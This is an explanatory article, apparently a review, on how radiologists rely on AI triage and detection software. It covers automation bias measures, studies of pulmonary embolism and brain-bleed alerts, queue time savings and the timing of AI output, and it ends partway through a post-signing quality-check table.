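Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in the first two rows in which her final answer was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the same share for the last two rows. A low RAIR is a sign of automation neglect, and a low RSR is a sign of automation bias. With appropriate reliance, both would equal 1.

Suppose two radiologists each disagree with the AI on 40 scans, and the AI is right on 20 of them. Both radiologists change their answer on 20 scans, so they change answers at the same rate. The first changes only the 20 answers she had got wrong, so her RAIR and RSR are both 1. The second changes 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so both of her scores are 0.5 and she is no more accurate than before.

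If a reader accepts the AI's output at random, her RAIR and RSR will add up to about 1 however often she accepts it, because accepting it more often raises RAIR and lowers RSR by the same amount. To raise the sum, she has to accept correct output more often than incorrect output.

Both measures require the reader to give a first answer before seeing the AI's output. Triage alerts usually arrive before the radiologist opens the scan, so ordinary hospital records don't usually contain that first answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 also used participants without expertise in the task, rather than specialists such as radiologists.

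### An AI trained on too much dengue

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind that shows how a skewed AI affects both measures. In it, 46 members of the British public decided from a list of symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, a tropical viral disease. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's and could then change their own. They did this for 60 patients with each of two AI models.

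The researchers had trained one model on equal numbers of the three diseases. About 90% of the other model's training cases were dengue, and this class imbalance made it diagnose dengue too often. The researchers chose the patients so that each model diagnosed 30 correctly and 30 incorrectly.

| Model | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| Mostly dengue | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

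Participants could tell right advice from wrong to some extent with the balanced model. With the skewed model, they rejected nearly all the advice that would have corrected them but still gave up a quarter of their own correct answers when the advice was wrong, so they did worse than if they had accepted advice at random.

The low RAIR may partly reflect sound reasoning by participants. The researchers had told them that dengue was very rare in Europe, but drew the patients from data with equal numbers of each disease. Participants who took dengue's rarity into account had good reason to reject a diagnosis of dengue, but doing so was scored as an error whenever the diagnosis was right.

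The researchers also looked for base rate neglect (the base rate fallacy). Before seeing any advice on a patient, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, as they should have, but they chose influenza about as often as a cold. The balanced model's advice moved them towards the more common disease. The skewed model's advice moved them towards dengue, doubling the odds that they chose it over a cold, compared with the effect of the balanced model's advice. As the session went on, participants using the skewed model also chose dengue more often before seeing its advice on a patient.

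RAIR and RSR can't detect this drift, because they treat the first answer as the person's own judgement. A participant could reject the advice on most patients and still come to think dengue was as common as the advice suggested. The researchers added the analysis of change over time after registering their plan, so the finding needs to be replicated. The participants were also lay people, and their AI was wrong half the time. If radiologists drift in the same way, a tool that raises too many alerts could gradually change how they read scans it hasn't flagged.

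## What triage alerts change in hospital practice

Hospital records show how radiologists respond to alerts about real patients, where the errors are not planted by researchers. However, often nobody has established which scans really contain a clot. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues assembled records of 117,063 CTPA scans, signed by 389 radiologists between 2012 and 2024 at eight sites of a US health system. The sites switched on the PE software at different times between August 2019 and July 2022.

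### How often radiologists accepted the output

This is the platform with the orange alert for a positive result and the grey mark for a negative one. The researchers had both the software's answer and the radiologist's diagnosis for 53,880 scans. Per 1,000 scans, these were:

| | Radiologist diagnosed PE | Radiologist diagnosed no PE |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged the scan | 89 | 17 |
| Software did not flag it | 16 | 878 |

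On average, radiologists agreed with 84% of the positive flags and 97% of the negative results. The paper concludes that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but the gap mostly reflects how rare PE is and is weak evidence of how much they trust a negative result. If every diagnosis in the table were correct, 16% of the alerts would be false and only 1.8% of the unflagged scans would contain a clot, so a radiologist who made no errors would disagree with the AI at those same rates.

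Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the AI's positive flags in the first year and 12–13% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They diagnosed pulmonary embolism on 2–3% of unflagged scans throughout.

### Learning, deference or better software

The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists learned which alerts to believe. They could also have stopped checking so carefully, or come to worry about the legal risk of overruling an alert that later proved right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave this open, because the rejection rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that 88 of every 100 alerts are correct and 12 are false:

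| | Correct alerts rejected | False alerts rejected | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Second year, if readers learned | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Second year, if readers deferred | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Readers who learned would now find 18 more clots per 100 alerts without misdiagnosing any more healthy patients. Readers who deferred would find 12 more, but they would also diagnose PE in six more healthy patients, who would usually then be given blood thinners.

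To tell the two apart, a hospital could take a random sample of flagged scans from each year and have experts re-read them without seeing the software's output or the original report. The sample has to include alerts that the radiologist accepted, because a false alert she accepted looks like agreement in the records. A sample of unflagged scans would show whether she had also begun to miss more of the clots that the software missed.

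The alerts may have changed too. The paper mentions improvements to the interface and describes the core functions as consistent, but makers update their algorithms. Aidoc, for example, told Radiology Business that a new version of its brain-bleed software was cleared in May 2022. If an update removes false alerts, rejections fall even if radiologists behave as before. The mix of hospitals in the average also changed, because four of the eight sites joined after the first year.

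The overall diagnosis rate is a weak clue. The software flagged 10.7% of scans, so accepting 18 more of every 100 alerts should have added about 1.9 PE diagnoses per 100 scans, nearly a fifth more than the usual ten. The researchers saw no such rise. That fits a drop in false alerts better than learning or deference, although the monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%, which could have hidden a rise of this size. Recording the software version with every alert would resolve much of this uncertainty.

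### Differences between readers

Some radiologists rejected half of their alerts, while others accepted nearly all. The researchers ranked radiologists each year by how often they rejected positive flags. The rate at the 95th percentile was about 65% at the start, 30% by year two and 50% by year five, while the median fell from about 20% to zero.

Part of this spread is noise. The 44 radiologists with the fewest scans read only 300 in total. At the average alert rate, they would have seen about 32 alerts, less than one each. Anyone who sees a single alert in a year has a rejection rate of 0% or 100%. The records are therefore better evidence that the average changed than that a minority of radiologists refuse to use the software.

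Radiologists' experience had no clear relation to how often they agreed with the AI, whereas in the experiments false output misled novices most. But agreement is a different measure from error, since a veteran and a novice could reject the same share of alerts but choose different ones. Women rejected 11.6% of positive flags and men 18.0%. That difference would be fairly unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.037), but it was one of many such comparisons in the paper. Radiologists rejected slightly fewer alerts at night than during the day (15.4% against 18.5%), as might be expected if tired readers defer more, but chance could explain a difference of that size.

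The platform also logged whether radiologists moved the cursor over the key image behind an alert. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often each one did this.

| Average share of alerts hovered over | Agreement with positive flags |
|---|---|
| 8% | 80.9% |
| 18% | 87.7% |
| 26% | 90.9% |
| 45% | 80.8% |

The paper suggests that radiologists who seldom hover bypass the alerts, while those who hover most check them and find reasons to reject them. It calls the middle level of use a possible "sweet spot".

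Doubt could just as well cause the hovering. A radiologist who has looked at the arteries and found nothing has a good reason to check what the software marked, but one who has already seen the clot does not. Those who disagree most would then hover most, and encouraging others to hover less would achieve nothing. Knowing the order of events within each scan would help test this, especially a record of what the reader thought before she looked at the marked image. The log also gives every hover a duration of exactly one minute, so it can't show how closely she looked. High agreement is desirable only if the alerts are right, so nobody can yet call any of these groups the best.

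### What the follow-up scans can show

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also found that 1,375 of 35,896 patients (3.8%) had a second CTPA scan within 30 days. The paper's percentages imply that in 48 of these patients only the radiologist had diagnosed PE on the first scan, and in 26 only the software had.

| First scan | Second scan: both found PE | Radiologist only | Software only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
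| Radiologist only (48 patients) | 7 | 15 | 0 | 26 |
| Software only (26 patients) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 17 |

In 26 of the 48 cases (54%) where the radiologist had overruled a negative result from the software, both she and the software found no clot on the second scan. Treatment could explain this even if her first diagnosis was right, because a patient diagnosed with PE normally receives blood thinners, which stop the clot growing while the body dissolves it. Even when the radiologist and the software had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one on the second scan only 36.1% of the time.

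The eight patients in the second row who were later confirmed to have a clot are more worrying. The radiologist may have dismissed a correct alert and left the clot untreated, or the clot may have formed after the first scan. She may also have been wrong about the 17 who turned out clear, since a small clot can dissolve without treatment.

Patients who return within a month are also more likely than others to have new or persistent symptoms, or a first result that their doctors doubted. When only the radiologist had diagnosed PE, 9.4% of patients returned, compared with 3.5% when the radiologist and the software agreed there was none. Follow-up scans therefore can't replace an expert review of the first scan.

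### Who was right when they disagreed

*AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes a study of Aidoc's software at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, covering 32,501 CTPA scans over 18 months. The software missed 15% of the confirmed clots. Chest radiologists reviewed the original scan whenever the software and the radiologist who first read it disagreed, and they sided with the first radiologist in 88.7% of these cases.

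| Disagreement | Approximate number of scans | Experts sided with the reader | Clots the experts confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the software found a PE | 181 | 85.6% | 26 |
| Only the reader found a PE | 538 | 89.8% | 483 |

The readers found 483 clots that the software had missed, so a negative result didn't stop them from searching. A hospital that relied on the software alone to rule out pulmonary embolism would have missed them.

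The radiologists had seen the software's output before they reported, so 483 against 26 is not evidence that radiologists working alone are far better than the software. If an alert pointed out a clot that a reader would otherwise have overlooked, and she then reported it, the study recorded an agreement. The 26 are only the clots that readers left out of their reports despite a correct alert.

*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* had the opposite result. Researchers ran PE software on scans that radiologists had already reported without it. Of 717 patients with a PE, the software missed 23 and the radiologists missed 60 (about 8%). If Northwell's radiologists had missed the same share without help, they would have overlooked about 270 clots, and the alerts would have prevented most of those misses. That figure is only an illustration, because the software in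 this study had a much higher measured sensitivity than Northwell's (96.8% against about 85%), so the patients or the products evidently differed.

Iversen also quotes a sensitivity of 99.2% for Northwell's "AI-informed radiologists". That is the figure you get if the 26 clots were the only ones they missed, out of roughly 3,220. The experts did not review scans on which the radiologist and the software agreed, so the figure leaves out the shared errors that automation bias would produce.

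The published percentages make the experts' verdicts look more solid than they are. *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* (Carey, 2024) describes an earlier analysis of the same 32,501 scans, presented at a conference. In that version, the software was right in 163 of 708 disagreements, or 23%, about twice the share in the published study. Of the clots, 3% were found only by the software and 12.5% only by the reader, a ratio of about 1 to 4, compared with about 1 to 19 in the published study. Readers did better than the software in both versions, but the size of their lead depends heavily on who judges the difficult scans and how they judge them.

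Northwell found these cases because it routinely compares reports with the software's output, sends disagreements to an expert and corrects the patient's report where necessary. This check probably mattered more than the study to the patients whose radiologists had overruled correct alerts.

### When a place further up the queue saves time

Triage software can save only the time that a scan would have spent waiting, so the benefit depends on how long the queue is. For a simple queue in which scans arrive at random, the average wait is:

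wait = P × s / (c × (1 − u))

Here, s is the average time to read a study, c is the number of radiologists, u is the share of time they are busy, and P is the chance that all of them are busy when a scan arrives. As u approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows very quickly.

Thompson and colleagues, including researchers from the FDA, compared 4,694 CTPA scans from before a hospital installed PE software with 6,558 from afterwards. They measured the time from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report, and built a computer model of the queue to predict how much time the software would save. The second and third columns below show the results of applying the formula to their measurements, with an average reading time of 6.15 minutes across all studies and a new study every 2.17 minutes in working hours or 3.19 minutes outside them.

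| Setting | Radiologists busy | Average wait without triage | Saving in the researchers' model | Saving observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours, three radiologists | 94% | 33 min | 29.6 min | 22.2 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays, three radiologists | 64% | 2.4 min | 2.1 min | 2.8 min |
| Working hours, four radiologists | 71% | 2.3 min | Close to zero | – |

The observed time saved during working hours was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 39 minutes, but the time saved outside working hours was not. In the model, a fourth radiologist would shorten the wait for every patient in the queue by about as much as the software does for patients with a flagged clot, but would cost more than the software.

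False alerts can reduce or cancel the benefit of triage, because a correctly flagged scan may have to wait behind falsely flagged ones. They had little effect at this hospital. Of every 10,000 studies of all kinds in the queue, about 32 showed a PE. The software would flag 29 of these and raise about 21 false alerts, so only about 50 studies would move ahead. If the same radiologists read only CTPA scans, and 15% of those showed a PE, the software would flag 222 of every 1,000, and flagged scans would often wait behind one another. Lowering the threshold has a similar effect, and if the software flagged every scan, the reading order wouldn't change.

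The model assumes that the software doesn't change how long radiologists take to read scans. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist quoted in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), argues that "detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down", because someone has to work out which detections are true. In a department where radiologists are already busy 94% of the time, even a small increase in average reading time would lengthen the queue for everyone.

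Thompson and colleagues also had to discard 5,327 of 16,579 scans, almost a third, because the records showed a report finished before the scan. Staff entered the scan's end time by hand, often late. This happened in both periods, so it may not have distorted the comparison much. The researchers didn't measure whether patients received treatment sooner.

### Alerts that arrive too late to reorder anything

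Once a radiologist has opened a scan, an alert can't move it up the queue. At the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the typical radiologist had opened the scan before the alert arrived in 99.7% of cases. When the alert came first, it arrived a median of 8.8 minutes before the radiologist opened the scan. These figures come from about 104,000 notifications, far more than the 5,700 or so scans flagged for PE, so they probably include other kinds of notifications. If the pattern holds for PE, the software served as a second opinion during the reading, although its makers sold it to reorder the queue.

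Diagnosis was no faster after the software was introduced. The average time from the doctor's order to the diagnosis was 3.57 hours before the software and 3.72 hours after. For patients with pulmonary embolism, it rose from 3.23 to 3.61 hours. The paper attributes this rise to longer review of flagged findings, but the time is measured from the order, so it also includes the wait for the scanner.

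The paper gives a more favourable account of productivity, since the average radiologist went from 5.3 to 10.4 CTPA scans a month while speed held steady. However, doctors were ordering many more of these scans, which raised monthly volume from about 300 in 2013 to between 1,200 and 1,600 by 2020–2022, and fewer radiologists shared them. Five more CTPA scans a month is also a tiny part of a radiologist's work. Deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, more than chance would explain, so mortality was not quite "roughly unchanged". The later period includes the Covid-19 pandemic, so it is unreasonable to credit or blame the software for either change.

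### Results from Alabama and Yale

Other hospitals have reported time savings ranging from none to very large. Thompson and colleagues list earlier studies, including one that found a statistically significant saving of 12 minutes for PE and another that found a non-significant saving of 7 minutes. The University of Alabama at Birmingham produced two of the more careful comparisons, both of Aidoc products and several years old.

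In the PE study, Steven Rothenberg and colleagues compared 1,023 patients whose scans radiologists read with the software to 503 whose scans they read without it. Hall (2023), in *Study Shows Mixed Results with AI Software for PE Detection*, reports that scans with a PE waited 11.3 minutes with the software and 21.5 minutes without it, but the whole examination took about 190 minutes in both groups. The software wasn't integrated with the worklist, so radiologists had to notice the alert and go to the scan themselves.

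The radiologists missed 6.1% of clots with the software and 12.3% without. Halving the number of missed clots would be a larger benefit than saving ten minutes, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?* quotes the researchers' call for larger samples to measure it. Much of the apparent gain may also have been in clots judged clinically insignificant, for which sensitivity was 86.4% with the software and 66.7% without. It isn't obvious that patients with such clots benefit from a diagnosis.

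*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, tested alerts shown in a pop-up widget. It compared 3,716 head CTs read without alerts in May and June 2021 with 6,238 read with them that autumn. Reports on scans with a bleed took 147.1 minutes on average without the alerts and 149.9 with them. Radiologists' sensitivity was 98.6% without the alerts and 98.9% with them, so there were very few missed bleeds for the software to catch.

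Specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%, the only significant difference in accuracy. At 99.3%, about 34 of the 4,870 autumn scans without a bleed would have been wrongly diagnosed as showing one, compared with about 10 at the earlier rate. The abstract also gives a positive predictive value of 99.7% with the alerts, but this is incompatible with a specificity of 99.3%, and the other figures imply a value of about 97.5%.

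Savage and colleagues did not randomise patients, so some other change between spring and autumn could have caused the drop. They suspected that the widget, which sat outside the worklist, had slowed radiologists down. Aidoc's Jerome Avondo objected in Radiology Business that radiologists often phone urgent results through before finishing the report, so measuring time to the final report can miss a faster warning. This is a fair criticism of nearly every turnaround study, though Aidoc offered no data on the phone calls.

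In April 2026, Michelle Li of Yale University presented a study that also tracked patients' care after the radiology report. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026), her team studied 484 emergency patients with the more dangerous forms of PE. They were treated either in 2017–2019, before the hospital had the software, or in 2020–2022, when alerts appeared in the worklist. Average turnaround was just over an hour in both periods. The time to blood thinners and the time to stronger treatment, with a clot-dissolving drug or removal of the clot, didn't differ significantly either. Patients stayed in hospital for 5.9 days before the software was introduced and 6.1 days after.

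Reports took about half an hour during the day and two hours at night, but patients from both shifts had similar breathing problems later. Li concluded that report speed probably doesn't limit recovery. That is plausible for patients this ill, whose doctors may start treatment before the report arrives. The study is less informative about milder cases, and the team had not validated its recovery score. An average over both shifts could also hide a gain at night, when this hospital had a queue worth reordering.

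### Where waits are long

Triage alerts save the most time on scans that radiologists would otherwise treat as routine. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, radiologists opened flagged outpatient head CTs after a median of 35 minutes, compared with 326 for unflagged ones. In the emergency department, the medians were 14 minutes for flagged scans and 16 for unflagged ones. Only 39 outpatient scans were flagged, but the direction of the effect matches the queue formula.

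*Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes an even larger change for non-urgent head CTs, from a median of 512 minutes to 19. The radiologists in that study didn't know that software had reordered the scans, so an alert can't have influenced their reading. This makes the study the cleanest evidence that reordering alone can work. Yap (2026) reports in *With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans* that a tool at Singapore General Hospital analyses scans within minutes, but that speed matters only if the scans would otherwise have waited longer.

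The evidence conflicts on whether triage alerts shorten hospital stays. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* includes a single-centre study in which the average stay for patients with intracranial haemorrhage fell from 10.9 to 9.6 days after the hospital adopted Aidoc's triage software. A before-and-after comparison at Yale found no such fall for patients with pulmonary embolism. Neither comparison can separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of other changes at the hospital.

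For incidental PE, one earlier study in Thompson and colleagues' list found that the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes, while another found no significant change. An alert may also affect whether anyone finds an incidental clot at all, since the radiologist is looking for something else. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* compared the last four months of 2022, before a hospital introduced PE software, with the same months of 2023. The share of routine scans with a reported incidental PE rose from 0.35% to 0.63%. But the software did not analyse 21.3% of the eligible scans in the second period, and it found only 60% of the clots when those scans are included.

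## Showing the AI's output before, during or after the reader's own judgement

At the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists had almost always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the software's answer reached them partway through their own reading. A hospital or manufacturer can instead choose when the output appears. There are four main designs:

| Design | What happens, in order |
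|---|---|
| From the start | The radiologist opens the scan with the AI's output showing, reads it and reports |
| On request | She opens the scan without the output, clicks if she wants to see it, and reports |
| After a first answer | She reads alone and records an answer, then sees the output and keeps or changes her answer |
| After signing | She reads and signs, a program compares her report with the output, and someone looks again if the two conflict |

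*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls software a concurrent reader if its output is available while the radiologist reads the scan, and a second reader if the output is available only afterwards. Triage alerts limit the choice of when to show the output, because a radiologist who sees a scan moved up the queue knows the AI's result before she opens the scan.

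### Output from the start

AI marks that are already on the screen when a radiologist opens a scan can point her to a finding she would have overlooked, and she reads the scan only once. The effect on reading time varies. AuntMinnie describes a randomised trial of lung cancer screening in which ten radiologists read 447 people's scans with AI and 464 people's without. They took 187 seconds per scan with the AI and 172 without, according to ReachMD, a difference that could be due to chance. They also advised follow-up scans about twice as often with the AI (15.3% against 7.4%), which helps patients only if some of the extra nodules are clinically important.

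In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, a junior and a senior radiologist both took longer with AI. The junior's median time was 122 seconds with AI and 107 without, and the senior's was 103 with and 89 without. Readers in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm experiment were faster with AI, perhaps because they were told to look at its marks first.

The main weakness of this design is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever information came first. If the output is wrong, the radiologist has no opinion of her own to compare it with. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* that she also can't "unsee" the marks. They worry most about trainees, who may never learn to find abnormalities on their own if marks are always present.

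### The 2022 test with veterinary radiologists

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether recording an answer first prevents anchoring. The participants were 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and said whether each of 33 findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's probabilities and flags along with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers, clicked a button to reveal the AI's, and could then revise. Median experience was nine years in both groups.

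| | AI from the start | AI after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that readers called present | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a colleague's opinion on a finding the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
| Images on which readers called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

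*Only for findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

The best evidence of anchoring comes from findings near the AI's threshold. The screen showed a red triangle beside any finding the AI scored at 60% or more, so a finding at 60% had a triangle while a nearly identical one at 59% did not. Readers who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 percentage points. Readers who first answered without it reported 25% and 40%, a jump of 15 points. They hardly changed their answers after seeing the triangles, so most of their jump must have occurred because the findings above the threshold were easier to see. The 13-point difference between the two jumps is a rough estimate of the triangle's effect when readers saw it from the start.

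This effect occurred mainly in less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, readers reported it about equally often in either order (67% and 65%). The researchers suggest that the radiologists worked harder on those findings and relied less on the flags.

Readers who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, or about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. They were in effect reading without AI, and avoided more of its errors because they ignored nearly all its advice, good or bad. Taken at face value, the table implies that they were two percentage points less accurate than readers who saw the AI's output from the start when the AI was right, and four points more accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, showing the output from the start gives better results whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds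 of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of findings. However, the differences are small enough to be chance, and overall accuracy is a crude measure when only 7% of the findings were present.

Fogliato and colleagues think readers resisted revising because they had to reopen work they had just finished. These readers were also less troubled when the AI disagreed with a judgement they had already made. When they saw a finding that needed immediate care and the AI had not flagged it, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% for readers who saw the AI's output from the start.

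The average time per image was about 190 seconds in both groups, although the readers who answered first were more inclined to say that the AI hadn't sped them up. Reading speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference of a minute, so it is weak evidence that answering first takes no extra time. The radiologists also had only one image per dog and no clinical history, and no patient's care depended on their answers.

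### What a first answer costs with human patients

Later studies in human imaging suggest that reading takes longer when the AI's output is shown after the reader's own judgement. In *Deep learning system improved detection efficacy of fetal intracranial malformations*, a randomised trial, readers of fetal brain ultrasound took a median of 6 seconds per image without AI, 7 with AI from the start and 11 with AI shown second.

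For lung nodules on CT, Singh and colleagues pooled three studies and found that reading took 78 seconds longer per scan when radiologists saw the AI's output after their own reading. In two studies that showed the output from the start, reading took 11 seconds less. Neither result was statistically significant, and the second estimate is too imprecise to be of much use, with a 95% confidence interval from 499 seconds faster to 476 seconds slower.

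Showing the AI's output after the reader's own judgement, rather than from the start, seems to increase sensitivity only slightly. In one of the pooled studies, the same six readers found 64% of nodules without AI, 80% with it from the start and 82% with it second. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, an earlier review, also put the advantage at about two percentage points and described showing the AI from the start as more practical for busy radiologists.

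A variant saves time by sending the radiologist back only when the AI suggests she missed something. *What is the Best Use of AI in CT Lung Cancer Screening?* (Hall, 2025) reports a Korean study's estimate that this design takes an average of 225 seconds per scan, compared with 164 without AI and 161 with AI from the start. According to AuntMinnie's *How can AI best help in LDCT lung cancer screening?*, the AI rated 38.8% of the 366 scans as more serious than the radiologist did, and each of these led to another reading.

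That time is probably an overestimate. The researchers built the scenario from two sessions, one with AI and one without, rather than observing anyone working this way. Adding 38.8% of the 161-second reading to the 164-second one gives 226 seconds, almost exactly their result, so they seem to have counted every second look as a complete new reading. A radiologist who only had to check one marked nodule could be much faster. Still, she would have to return to more than a third of her scans, so second looks wouldn't really be exceptions.

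### Can a reader who has committed still be misled?

Radiologists are often advised to read the scan before looking at the AI's output. This makes most sense for scans on which the software finds nothing, because the radiologist finishes her search before she learns the result. A designer can't get the same benefit by showing marks early and withholding negative results, since the absence of marks would reveal a negative result.

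People who answer before seeing the AI's output can still change a correct answer afterwards. In Rainey and colleagues' experiment with arm and hand X-rays, participants gave an answer before they saw any AI output. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. The students among them gained about as much from correct output (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from wrong output (9.6 points). If these effects did not depend on how often the AI was right, it would have to be right in more than about 26% of cases to help the whole group on balance, and in more than about 42% to help the students.

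A direct comparison in mammography found almost no difference between showing the AI's rating before and after the radiologist's own judgement. AuntMinnieEurope reports that six radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI ratings in 36% of readings when they saw the rating first, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI rating in 34% when they saw it second. With only 180 readings of each kind, either order could be safer by several percentage points. The two figures may also measure slightly different things, because a radiologist who saw the AI's wrong rating first, but would have chosen it anyway, could count as having followed it. If so, the 36% overstates the harm of showing the AI first, and having radiologists judge first looks even less protective.

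In the pathology trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists did worse with AI than without it in 32 readings, but only 12 of these met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. People don't always give the same answer when they look at an image again, so some answers get worse for reasons unrelated to the AI.

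It isn't clear why the veterinary radiologists kept their answers while the mammography readers changed so many of theirs. The size of the change may have mattered. The planted mammography ratings were only one category away from the AI's original ones, so accepting one may have felt like a minor adjustment, whereas the veterinary radiologists would have had to add or withdraw a finding.

A reader may revise her answer in the right direction without looking at the image again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked residents who saw the AI's output after rating a mammogram why they had changed their minds. Their reasons for changing a rating were split fairly evenly between a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the AI than in themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason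 was trust in the AI. Requiring readers to look at the marked region before changing an answer would address this more directly than only controlling when they see the AI's output.

Readers can also revise their judgements after seeing the AI's output without becoming more accurate. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients by ultrasound. Their advice on whether to take a biopsy was correct 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's output and 69.2% after.

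The mammography comparison nonetheless proposes an unaided first reading as part of a safer workflow. The rates it reports don't support this as protection against wrong advice, but a first reading does give trainees practice and provide a baseline for measuring the AI's influence.

The timing of the AI's output may also affect who gets the blame. Penn State reported in March 2026 on an experiment in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. They were almost 50% more likely to side against him if he had read the scan only once, after the flag, than if he had read it both before and after. Reading twice made him look more careful. In both versions described in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, he saw the AI's output and reported no bleeding, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving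 drug and suffered the same brain damage.

### Output on request, and other ways to make people think first

A step in an interface that makes people think before they take advice is called a cognitive forcing function. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such steps with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Fogliato and colleagues describe several kinds that came out of this line of research:

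- The person has to answer before the advice appears.
- The advice appears only if the person asks for it.
- The program is deliberately slow, so the person has time to form a view while it loads.

In that research, people relied less on the AI and performed better, but they took longer, trusted the AI less and were less willing to work with it. The benefit may also depend on the user. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites Buçinca and colleagues' finding that people with a low "need for cognition", meaning little inclination to think hard, are more likely to over-rely on AI. Those people may also be the least likely to use a pause to think.

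Most participants in this research were lay people, and even among them, answering before seeing the AI's output had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one experiment in which answering first slightly improved predictions and another in which it made no detectable difference. Evidence from clinicians is just as inconclusive about order. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Clinicians working with the AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone in either order.

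The eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues (2025), in which radiologists using AI looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, also tested showing some of the AI's output only on request. Hall (2025) gives the details in *Mammography Study*. Twelve radiologists with 4 to 32 years of screening experience read 150 mammograms with and without Transpara, a commercial product. The AI's overall category for the examination was available straight away, but its marks showing the location of suspected cancers appeared only when the radiologist clicked a button.

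| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Time until the eyes reached the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |

The differences in reading time, time to reach the lesion, sensitivity and specificity were not statistically significant. The researchers think radiologists reached the lesion no sooner with the AI because they began with their usual search and clicked the button afterwards. If that is right, a button can preserve some independent reading without making it compulsory, while adding almost no time. However, nobody in the study read with the marks showing from the start, so we can't tell how much of this was due to the button.

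In an accompanying editorial, Harvard researcher Jeremy Wolfe pointed out that cancers were far more common in the study than in ordinary screening. He put the prevalence in a North American screening population at about 0.4% and noted that readers miss a larger share of cancers as prevalence falls. Radiologists who rarely expect a cancer may also click less often.

If the AI's output appears only on request, the radiologist is most likely to ask for it when something already worries her, but it could help most on a scan where she has noticed nothing. To catch findings she has missed, a hospital needs a check that doesn't depend on her asking.

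### A check after signing

*Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes such a check at a US health system that used Aidoc's software for brain bleeds, PE and broken neck bones. The check covered all urgent CT scans for these conditions between March 2020 and September 2022. The AI's output was available while radiologists read the scans, but they didn't always look at it. After a radiologist reported, a language-processing program flagged the scan if the report was negative, the AI had given a high probability of a positive finding, and nobody had viewed the AI's output. The system then emailed a quality team, which arranged a second review.

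| | Number of scans |
|---|---|
| Urgent CT scans | 111,674 |
| Positive according to the AI | 12,412 |
| Flagged by the check | 46 |
| Missed diagnoses confirmed | 26 |

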